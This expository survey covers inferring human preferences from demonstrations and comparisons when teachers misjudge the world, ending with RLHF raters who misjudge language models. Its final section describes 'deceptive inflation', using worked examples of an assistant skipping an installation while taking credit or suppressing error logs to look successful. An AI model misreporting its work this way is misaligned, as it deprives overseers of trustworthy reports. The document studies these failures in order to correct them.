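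highest rating × (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ))^(1/n)

where π is the Boltzmann policy that the user has in mind. If the user would have chosen the robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and the highest rating is 5, the expected rating is 5 × √0.36, or 3.

GeReL adds a bell-curve prior over the reward weights and a prior over the possible outcomes of each action. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the method uses *variational inference*, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution until it is as close to the posterior as possible. It estimates the direction of each adjustment by sampling rewards and beliefs and checking how well they explain the ratings.

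Gong and Zhang first tested GeReL with simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid, with a prize in one corner and a penalty in another. Some users thought the "up" and "down" buttons were reversed. Others had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
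| Herman and colleagues' method, adapted to ratings | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL with the belief fixed at the real dynamics | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum entropy IRL with the real dynamics | 23.32 | 28.02 |

In the reversed case, the reward estimates from the two methods that ignored the false belief moved towards the opposite of the true reward. GeReL also estimated the beliefs much more accurately than the adapted method. The test favoured GeReL, because these users formed their ratings from a reward and a belief much as it assumes. Its error of about 12 was still roughly half that of the methods that ignored the belief.

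The user study concerned a robot that fetches coffee. In the rain it can carry an umbrella, but it may then spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another a wheeled one, each on the same seven demonstrations. Gong and Zhang recruited 20 people online for each group and kept 12 in each after removing careless or very quick responses. They had decided that the humanoid would spill less often. Before watching, participants answered two questions on a five-point scale:

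| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

Participants therefore misjudged which robot was more likely to spill. From the ratings alone, GeReL inferred that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry. Both inferences matched the participants' answers. When people's beliefs were fixed to the real dynamics, the same method inferred that they cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

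The study suggests that ignoring a false belief can reverse an inferred preference outside a simulation as well. But the reversal comes from comparing two groups of 12 people, and the differences in their answers were only just significant. The "true" preference was also a single answer on a questionnaire, and answering the questions first may have made people's ratings of the demonstrations more consistent with their answers.

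### Learning the planner from many tasks

A learner could try to learn how a person plans instead of listing the mistakes they might make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use a neural network that produces a policy from a map and a reward. Training the network on a person's behaviour gives a model of their planner. The learner can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matches the person's behaviour on a new map.

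To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This alone does not exclude the reversed pair, so they add one of two further assumptions. In the first version, the learner is given the person's reward on some tasks, as in inverse soft Q-learning, and uses those tasks to learn the planner. The second version assumes that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

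The test used 8,000 demonstrations by simulated teachers on 14-by-14 grids. Some teachers planned perfectly, some were short-sighted, and two kinds gave too much weight to the present. "Overconfident" teachers overestimated the chance of the most likely outcome and "underconfident" teachers underestimated it, so both had false beliefs about the dynamics. Each kind of teacher also had a version with Boltzmann noise. The scores below show how much reward a robot would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

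| What the learner assumes or learns | All teachers | Overconfident, no noise | Overconfident, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect planner | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Assumes a Boltzmann planner | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Learns both, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Learns both, starting from nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

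Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but not for every kind of teacher. With noisy, overconfident teachers, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption, depending on the version.

The last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. When the learner had no reason to think the teacher competent, the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Yet it correctly predicted 72.8% of the overconfident teachers' moves on new maps, compared with 63.7% for the learner that started from a perfect planner, so predictive accuracy did not reveal that the inferred rewards were wrong.

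Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. With perfect teachers, a learner that calculated plans exactly scored 98.1%, while the two learned planners scored 86.9% and 86.2%. This loss exceeded most of the gains from learning the biases, though better planning networks than those of 2019 would reduce it. The grids were also a mild test of false beliefs. Even with the wrong model of the teacher, exact calculation scored 97.5% for overconfident teachers who made no slips. A robot could do well just by finding the square the teacher liked best, and an overconfident teacher's behavior usually still shows which square that is.

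### When more environments help

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour reveals when the learner knows the dynamics the person plans with. Rearranging the soft Bellman equations gives

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The behaviour determines π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of V, this formula gives exactly one reward that produces the observed behaviour. Observing behaviour in a single environment therefore leaves one free number for each state, the value of V there.

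A second environment with the same reward can remove this freedom. The two formulas for R must agree, which gives

(1/β) log [π₁(a | s) / π₂(a | s)] = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) V₁(s′) − γ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) V₂(s′)

Each state has one such equation for every action but only two unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which never affects choices. A different discount factor can serve the same purpose as different dynamics. The method fails if adding a suitable shaping term to the reward in each environment can make the two results identical, a condition that *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states in other terms. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the behaviour can cause large errors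 in the inferred reward.

Their learner estimates T from the transitions that really occur, so the theorem gives no protection against false beliefs. Suppose someone removes the kerb and the real risk of a fall becomes 10%, but nobody tells the teacher. She already believed in that risk, so she still takes the detour 96% of the time. A learner that trusts the real dynamics must explain the first environment by a dislike of edges worth 10.6. In the second, it must solve

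0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × F − 10.6 = −4.6

which gives F = 6. The two environments have identified a single reward, and under that reward a fall is as good as a successful trip along the edge.

If the teacher's beliefs are unknown too, counting equations and unknowns gives a rough estimate of how much more data the learner needs. In a grid with 49 squares and four actions, behaviour on one task supplies 147 independent equations, three for each square. An unrestricted reward for each square and action has 196 unknowns, so if every task has a new unknown reward, each task adds more unknowns than equations. If the reward depends only on the square, it has 49 unknowns, and each task supplies 98 more equations than unknowns. An unrestricted belief about the dynamics has 9,408 unknowns, so the learner would then need at least 96 tasks. If the learner assumes that the teacher expects each move to end on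 the same square or one of its four neighbours, the belief has at most 784 unknowns, and eight tasks might be enough. Both figures are minimums and assume that the teacher's belief is the same in every task.

### Teachers whose errors shrink

A learner can avoid modelling a teacher's false belief if the teacher eventually corrects it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers two ways a teacher might improve and finds that they reveal different amounts about the teacher's preferences.

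A *no-regret* teacher's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, so the learner can do well by treating the teacher's latest action as the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single repeated choice, the learner's total loss is at most 1 more than the teacher's. But the learner can't tell how much better the best action is than the others. If a teacher always picks the first option, the others might be worth nothing to them or just as much as the first, because their loss is zero in both cases.

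The other kind of teacher follows the Boltzmann rule on estimates that approach the truth. This teacher keeps choosing worse options in proportion to their value, so the learner can infer the whole reward from how often each option has come up:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log frequency of a − average log frequency), plus a constant

If the teacher's total error after T steps grows no faster than √T, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error tends to zero. The guarantee becomes weaker when some options are very rare. In tasks with several states, the guarantee covers the Q-values instead of the reward, and the paper leaves open whether the learner can also guarantee a small total divergence between the Boltzmann policy implied by its estimates and the one implied by the true values.

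Suppose the teacher on the platform notices the kerb after 50 trips, and the learner estimates her dislike of edges from her overall detour rate. The estimate falls from about 4.3 after 100 trips to 0.7 after 1,000 and less than 0.1 after 10,000, because the first 50 trips make up an ever smaller share of the record.

If she never notices the kerb, the estimate does not improve. The learner can't find this out by watching her, because someone who had finished learning and really did dislike edges would also take the detour a steady 96% of the time.

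## What pairwise comparisons assume about the teacher's beliefs

A teacher who compares two recordings of a robot can see what happened in each, so she doesn't have to predict the effects of the robot's actions as she would if she were steering it. Her beliefs still matter, because a short clip usually ends before the task is finished and she has to judge how the robot would have continued. Some models of that judgement let a learner recover what she wants even when she misunderstands how the world works.

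*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. A neural network learned a reward from their answers while the program practised maximising the latest version of that reward.

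The model of the teacher is the Boltzmann rule with two options. If f is a clip's score, then

P(A over B) = exp(f(A)) / [exp(f(A)) + exp(f(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(f(B) − f(A)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(f(A)) gives the second form, the logistic function of the difference in scores. The formula leaves out β, which only rescales the rewards. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since careless mistakes happen even when one clip is far better. This keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

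### Adding up the rewards in a clip

Christiano and colleagues used the simplest score, the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip:

f = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Partial return ignores everything after the last frame, so the teacher's beliefs about the world have no effect on it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) gives an example where that seems wrong. One clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash. In the other, a car avoids crashing into the wall but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

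Christiano and colleagues' own results suggest that people look ahead. On some tasks, human feedback trained the program better than the true reward did. The researchers thought this might be because people's answers gave credit for progress towards the goal.

Teachers who give credit for progress can also mislead a learner. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a teacher who judges single moves partly by where they lead, and a learner that assumes the teacher judges them by partial return, which counts only the reward from the move itself. They prove that with unlimited data, the learned reward is the teacher's value function plus a constant. The learner therefore treats every useful intermediate place as a goal. In their example, a robot must pass through a place with a reward of −1 to reach one with a large reward, after which it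 faces a long wait before it can try again. The intermediate place has a high value, so a robot that maximises the learned reward stays there for good and earns an average reward of −1, the worst possible result.

The teacher in this example has no false beliefs. If she did, the learner would turn those into rewards too. The example is extreme because it needs a goal the robot can rarely visit and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems in more realistic settings but leave a general proof to future work.

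### Judging the decisions in a clip

Knox and colleagues proposed scoring a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

Q\* is the ordinary Q-value under the real dynamics, and V\*(s) is the Q-value of the best action in state s. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret. The score f is the regret with its sign reversed, also known as the *cumulative advantage*. If every action has a certain outcome, the intermediate values cancel and leave

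f = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

so the car that escapes the wall scores well because its situation has improved.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The average log loss on these choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice the person made, and the partial return model about 54%. Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. The regret model also needed fewer comparisons to learn a reward that led to near-optimal driving.

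Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons reveal which policies are best if the teacher follows the regret model, but may not if the teacher follows the partial return model. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move does not change the difference in partial return between two clips of equal length. But if the reward for each move was originally −1, it is now +1, and a robot whose task ends at the goal will avoid the goal forever.

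These benefits depend on the teacher knowing V\* and Q\*, and therefore the real dynamics. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at recognising good decisions where they have less expertise. Their experiment provides little evidence about false beliefs, because they taught participants the rules of the game and discarded the answers of those who did poorly on a comprehension test.

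### Adding the teacher's own forecast

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy, proposes a score that leaves room for a mistaken teacher. The *bootstrapped return* adds the teacher's own estimate of what will follow the clip:

f = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(end)

V need not be correct. The learner treats r and V as two separate unknowns and fits both to the teacher's choices.

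Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the three scores with a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. In clip A it moves one cell left, and in clip B it moves two cells right. The teacher wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. To put numbers on this, suppose the grid is a row of seven cells with the treasure in the seventh, and the robot starts in the second. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the treasure gives 10.

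| Score | The teacher thinks the left end is | Clip A | Clip B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | (makes no difference) | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Cumulative advantage | a wall | −2 | 0 | 12% |
| Cumulative advantage | a way through | 0 | −3 | 95% |
| Bootstrapped return | a wall | 3 | 5 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return | a way through | 8 | 5 | 95% |

For instance, a teacher who believes the way through exists thinks that clip A leaves the robot one move from the treasure, a position worth 9, so the bootstrapped return is −1 + 9 = 8. Cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here because both clips start in the same cell and moves are deterministic. But if the teacher chooses A 95% of the time, a learner's conclusions depend on which score it uses.

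- A learner that assumes partial return needs clip A to be better by 3, when the true rewards make it better by only 1. It explains the other 2 as a reward for something in clip A, such as reaching the left-hand cell.
- A learner that assumes cumulative advantage, and knows about the wall, looks for a reward that would make going left the best decision. It infers a large reward for moving left from the leftmost cell, so its robot drives to the wall and keeps pushing against it.
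- A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can put the appeal of the left-hand cell into V. When it has finished learning, it discards V and plans with r and the real map, so its robot goes right.

The learner can separate the reward r from the teacher's forecast V by comparing clips that end in the same place. Suppose that in clip C the robot moves right, then left twice, ending in the same cell as in clip A. The teacher's forecast is then the same for both clips and cancels out. She chooses A over C 88% of the time whatever she thinks about the wall, which shows that two extra moves reduce the reward by 2. The learner can then infer from the teacher's preference for A over B that she values the left-hand cell 2 more than the cell where B ends.

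This method works because the clips show both what the robot did and what happened. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may therefore require weaker assumptions with comparisons than with demonstrations. In Shaheen and colleagues' trial, however, participants compared routes that Elfie never walked, so their beliefs affected more than the forecast at the end.

### The alignment theorem

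Marklund and Van Roy give a general guarantee for the bootstrapped return. It rests on two axioms:

- There is a reward function such that the teacher prefers one possible future to another whenever it has the higher expected total reward.
- The teacher prefers one clip to another whenever she prefers the whole future she imagines following from it.

The teacher imagines the future in the second axiom using a fixed picture of how the robot will act and how the world will respond, and this picture can be completely wrong. The *alignment theorem* then states that some pair of r and V accounts for all her preferences between clips, and that in every such pair, r ranks all possible futures as she does.

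The proof uses clips with the same ending, so V cancels and the teacher's choices show which single steps she finds better or worse. To find out how much better, one can compare a long clip that repeats a middling step with a long clip that mixes the best and worst steps. The proportion of best steps at which she is indifferent determines the middling step's reward on a scale from worst to best. Any two rewards that fit her preferences can therefore differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

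The guarantee needs a great deal of data because it assumes that the learner eventually knows the teacher's preference between every pair of clips, including very long ones. The definition of a clip also includes sequences that could never happen in the real world. The teacher can make mistakes, as long as she picks the clip she prefers more than half the time. If her choices follow the logistic formula exactly, short clips are enough.

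The teacher must also believe that what happens in a clip has no permanent effect on how often the robot will visit each state. A teacher does not meet this condition if they think a fall would end the robot's work for good, while a robot that stays up would carry on indefinitely. By adding imaginary states and actions to the model, a corollary extends the theorem to some teachers who break the second axiom, such as one who ignores everything after the clip.

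Finally, the teacher's beliefs about the world have to stay the same while she watches. But a clip of the robot bumping into the left-hand wall would probably change her beliefs about the grid. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that a later model could give her a range of possible beliefs and let each clip update them.

One test of the method used a five-by-five grid and two simulated teachers who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One teacher knew that the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The second teacher placed a high value on all four corners, and so made quite different choices. The learner recovered the same reward from both teachers, using random clips of three states each.

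It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the grid had only 25 cells. At three to five seconds per answer, one person would need between 12 and 21 hours. Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the teacher's forecasts by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in V then far outweighed differences in reward. Showing her only pairs of clips with the same ending made learning faster, especially when the forecasts were large. Both teachers chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment shows that the calculation works but gives no evidence about how real people choose.

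### Outcomes or decisions

The bootstrapped return assumes that people judge a clip by how things turned out. Knox and colleagues' regret model assumes that people judge the decisions made in the clip, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins. Whether the bootstrapped return can correct for a false belief depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions.

Suppose Anna, who wrongly thinks the edge path carries a 10% risk of a fall, watches two clips, one of the robot reaching the door safely along the edge and one of it taking the detour. If she judges outcomes, the edge clip scores 6 and the detour clip scores 2. With β = 0.5 she picks the edge clip 88% of the time, and her false belief does no harm. If she judges decisions, she sees the edge clip as a reckless choice that happened to work, with a regret of 6.6, and she picks the detour clip 96% of the time. V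 cannot explain this preference, because both clips end at the door. A learner using the bootstrapped return would therefore infer a dislike of edges worth 10.6, the same mistake it would make from her demonstrations.

Marklund and Van Roy work out whether a learner with unlimited data and the correct dynamics would arrive at a suitable reward in each case:

| How the teacher chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
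|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can handle a teacher who uses partial return by setting V to zero everywhere. In the second row, a learner that assumes partial return mistakes the teacher's advantages for rewards, an error that *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) also examines. This is harmless when the teacher's beliefs about the dynamics are correct, because the advantages over a whole run add up to the total reward minus the value of the starting state. That value is the same for every policy starting there, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. When the teacher's beliefs are false, the advantages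 are based on the wrong dynamics, and none of the three learners can correct for this.

Knox and colleagues' data cannot show whether people judge outcomes or decisions, because every move in their game had only one possible outcome. In that case, regret depends only on the rewards in the clip and the values of its first and last states. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a version with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. They asked one group of ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to where the van ended up. Instead, this wording moved people's choices significantly towards judging the decisions, compared with a neutral question.

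In the version without tunnels, asking nine people which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved their choices slightly but significantly towards partial return. When the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret, with around 40 people in each group, choices moved clearly towards whichever number people saw. People can evidently judge clips in several ways, and the wording of a question can change which one they use. A designer who relies on the bootstrapped return therefore has to get people to judge outcomes, and the tunnel experiment suggests that this may be difficult. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the true rules and left the bootstrapped return to future work.

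*SP3O* (2026) uses one alternative, a score between partial return and regret. This score includes the value of the clip's last state and action, on the grounds that people can extrapolate from what they have seen.

### Beliefs about the robot's own ability

What happens after a clip ends depends on both how the world works and how well the robot will act. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a teacher recommends it to a clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

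Their *belief-based preference model* changes one part of the regret model. Where regret assumes that the robot will act perfectly after each action, this model uses the policy b that the teacher expects the robot to follow once it has been trained:

P(A over B) = exp(α F(A)) / [exp(α F(A)) + exp(α F(B))]

F = Σ γᵗ [Q_b(sₜ, aₜ) − V_b(sₜ)]

Q_b and V_b are the values of actions and states for a robot that follows b, and α has the same role as β. If the teacher expects the robot to act optimally, this model becomes the regret model with discounting.

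Dandekar and colleagues then define the teacher's ideal belief as one whose resulting choices, on a fixed set of clips, would train the best robot. If comparisons are unlimited and error-free and the robot can learn anything, the teacher should ideally expect perfect behaviour. When the robot has limits, a more modest expectation can be better.

They also bound the cost of a wrong belief. Suppose the teacher's estimate of Q for one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. Then

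reward with her belief ≥ reward with the ideal belief − δ / (1 − γ)

where both rewards are expected discounted totals. A small δ changes nothing if the best action still looks best to her. If δ is large enough to make a worse action look best, the robot takes that action whenever it is in that state and loses at most δ each time. Even if it were in that state at every step, discounting would limit the total to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the robot loses at most 5.

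The proof assumes that each clip shows a single move, that the teacher makes no random errors, and that the trained robot always acts in line with her choices. It also assumes that the ideal belief accurately estimates how the trained robot will do. If the teacher is wrong about several actions, the bound uses the largest δ, and a tighter version weights each error by how often the robot visits the state where it occurs. Another version allows for random errors, but it also depends on how much the actions in that state differ in value. The bound does not cover neural networks, where a wrong belief about one state can change the robot's behaviour in others.

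### A clumsy robot in a small grid

Dandekar and colleagues studied robots with limited ability in a seven-by-seven grid that had a goal worth 200 and two cliff squares worth −200. The robot made a random move with probability ε, and a simulated teacher who believed this probability was ε′ chose between clips. An algorithm called *contrastive preference learning* then turned the choices into a policy without first learning a reward. The table gives the trained robot's average return.

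| The teacher believes ε′ is | True ε = 0 | True ε = 0.1 | True ε = 0.3 | True ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the robot was very clumsy, a teacher who expected it to be perfect taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell. But when ε was 0.1, a teacher with the same false belief got more than twice the return of one who knew the truth.

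Teachers with more accurate beliefs did not always do better, either. Those who believed that ε was 0.1 did worse than those who believed it was 0 in every column, even when the true value was 0.3 or 0.5. When the robot was perfect, teachers who believed ε was 0.5 did about as well as those who believed it was 0.1, and much better than those who believed it was 0.3. At a true ε of 0.3, the correct belief led by only 0.37, and the confidence intervals of the top two results overlapped slightly. The table is good evidence that beliefs about ability can matter a lot, but not that performance falls steadily as those beliefs become less accurate.

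This experiment also shows that the effect of a teacher's false belief depends on how the learner uses her comparisons. In Marklund and Van Roy's method, the learner separates the teacher's forecast from her reward and then plans for itself, so it can discard a wrong forecast. Contrastive preference learning has no separate planning step, so the robot's behaviour directly reflects whatever the teacher assumed about its ability.

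### A crash video before the questions

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real people's beliefs about a car's ability affect their choices. They randomly assigned participants to watch a video of a simulated self-driving car overtaking safely and obeying traffic laws, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same road for the same length of time, but the car was faster in one and more careful in the other. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

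The researchers collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 remained after attention checks and other filters. They then randomly removed some to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes preferred the careful clips more than those who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crashes would be 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one).

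People therefore gave different answers about the same clips depending on what they had seen the car do before. Dandekar and colleagues attribute this to beliefs about the car's ability, which is less certain because a crash video could also make someone more nervous about driving in general. They asked participants which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 rated the replies of those who had seen the crashes as less favourable about the car's safety. This supports their explanation but does not rule out general nervousness. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. The videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences, so this filter could have changed the size of the difference.

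### Calibration and manipulation

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling teachers about a robot's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them how it behaves before they compare clips. If training alternates with rounds of comparisons, teachers can watch the latest version of the robot before each round.

A video that corrects people's beliefs can also be used to steer them. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration from manipulation by whether the behaviour shown is representative. Showing an unfiltered sample of what the robot does calibrates teachers, but hiding its failures to get the answers one wants manipulates them, which undermines their autonomy and makes the reward less reliable. The videos in their own experiment would be unsuitable for real training by this standard, because the researchers chose them to make the car look either competent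 or dangerous.

A representative sample of the robot's behavior can still mislead the teacher early in training. Dandekar and colleagues' theory depends on what the teacher believes about the finished robot, but a robot that has barely started learning may crash constantly. A teacher who has just watched it crash might steer it away from roads that it could later drive safely. Repeating the demonstrations as the robot improves should reduce this problem, but Dandekar and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure in a full round of training with human teachers.

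## People who rate language models and misjudge the consequences

Companies train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from comparisons of answers much as Christiano and colleagues' network learned from comparisons of clips. A rater often can't see what the model did to produce an answer and rarely sees what happens when someone acts on it, so she scores the answer based on what she believes about both.

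*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and rated it highly. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which language models led people with little time or expertise to overrate answers and computer programs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferring a fluent wrong answer as a common error in comparison data.

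Anna's belief about the platform did not depend on what the learner did, but a language model in training can cause its rater's false belief. An answer scores better when it leads the rater to make a mistake in its favour, and training then makes such answers more common.

### Scoring what the log shows

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep the Boltzmann rule but apply it to the return the rater expects, given what she can see. If o and o′ are what she sees of two attempts at a task, she prefers the first with probability

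P(o over o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [E(o) − E(o′)]))

E(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Here s is a complete course of events, G(s) is its total reward, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. Her belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. Standard RLHF leaves out B and treats E as if it were G.

In one example, a software assistant has installed the programming language Python and may go on to install NumPy, an add-on for numerical work. The installation succeeds half the time. By default the log records only failures, so a success leaves the same log as no attempt. The assistant can also produce a long log that reports success, but the user finds the long log a nuisance. In one version, she values a success with the default log at 6, a success with the long log at 5, skipping NumPy at 1, and a failure at 0.

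A trusting rater who sees nothing about NumPy in the log thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant installed it. She values that log at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. A suspicious rater puts the chance at 10% and values the same log at 1.5.

| What the assistant does | True average return | How it looks to the trusting rater | How it looks to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
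| Installs NumPy with the long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The default log is best, but the trusting rater's feedback teaches the assistant to skip the work and take the credit, while the suspicious rater's feedback teaches it to produce the long log.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the learned policy with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the learned policy looks better than the best one, and that the rater overestimates it by more on average.
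- *Overjustification* means that the learned policy is worse than the best one, and that the rater underestimates it by less on average. The assistant gives up real value to make a better impression.

Neither definition requires the assistant to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the learned policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. This difference is larger for the learned policy, so its average overestimate must be larger than the best policy's or its average underestimate must be smaller.

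### Recovering the true return

A learner that knows the rater's belief can sometimes correct for the error. The suspicious rater thinks a silent log has a 0.1 chance of being a quiet success and a 0.9 chance of meaning NumPy was skipped, and values the log at 1.5. From other logs, which show the same steps in different combinations, the learner can infer that skipping NumPy is worth 1. It then solves 0.1 × W + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 and finds that W, the value of a quiet success, is 6.

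This calculation depends on knowing how suspicious she is. A learner that assumed her trust was 20% instead of 10% would infer that a quiet success is worth only 3.5. It would then value the default log at 1.75 and go back to producing the long one. Lang and colleagues prove that if the error in the assumed belief is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to it, but an error of ten percentage points is already too large here.

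Even an exact model of the rater's belief may not be enough. Comparisons determine the return, up to an added constant, only if every change to the rewards that affects some return also affects the return the rater expects from at least one log. Another of Lang and colleagues' examples does not meet this condition. An assistant installing graphics software can suppress error messages, and a successful installation looks the same in the log either way. The rater's choices therefore determine only an average of two returns, and a reward that strongly favours suppressing messages can fit those choices perfectly. In one version, suppressing errors looks worth 4.5 but is worth 3, while logging them openly is worth 3.5. A learner with the correct belief model still chose to suppress them.

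In four simulated settings, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the learner that modelled the rater's belief found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback had left the return ambiguous. The simulated rater followed the formula exactly, so these tests confirm the mathematics but don't show that real raters follow it.

### Modelling what the rater thinks happened

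People don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events inside a computer. Lang and Forré instead describe the rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole. Her score and the true value use the same weights:

score = Σ weight × how strongly she believes the feature is present

true value = Σ weight × how strongly the feature is present

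To find the weights, the learner needs a lot of prior information. It must be given the features that matter, how strongly each one is present in any possible behaviour, and how strongly the rater believes each one is present in the behaviour she sees.

Suppose a rater values valid code at 3 and a security hole at −10. She reviews two valid programs that each have a hole. She notices the first hole and gives that program −7, but misses the second and gives that program 3. If the learner assumes she noticed both holes, it treats the programs as having the same features and an average score of −2, so it infers that a hole is worth −5. If it is told which hole she missed, it infers the correct −10.

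If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the weight on holes has no effect on her scores, so the learner can't infer it and might even reward holes. Lang and Forré give a similar example and show that adding one program in which the rater notices the problem is enough to fix this. In general, if the weights could be anything, the learner can recover the true values if and only if the features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believes she has seen. She can make mistakes, but she has to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time.

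The model of the rater's beliefs can use different concepts from her own, but for any weights she might have, it must be able to reproduce both her scores and the true values. Lang and Forré call this *covering*. If the scores also leave no ambiguity within the covering model, the learner recovers the true values without knowing the rater's feature list. A broader model is more likely to cover her beliefs but may leave more ambiguity. Covering requires the model to reproduce the scores and values exactly, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work.

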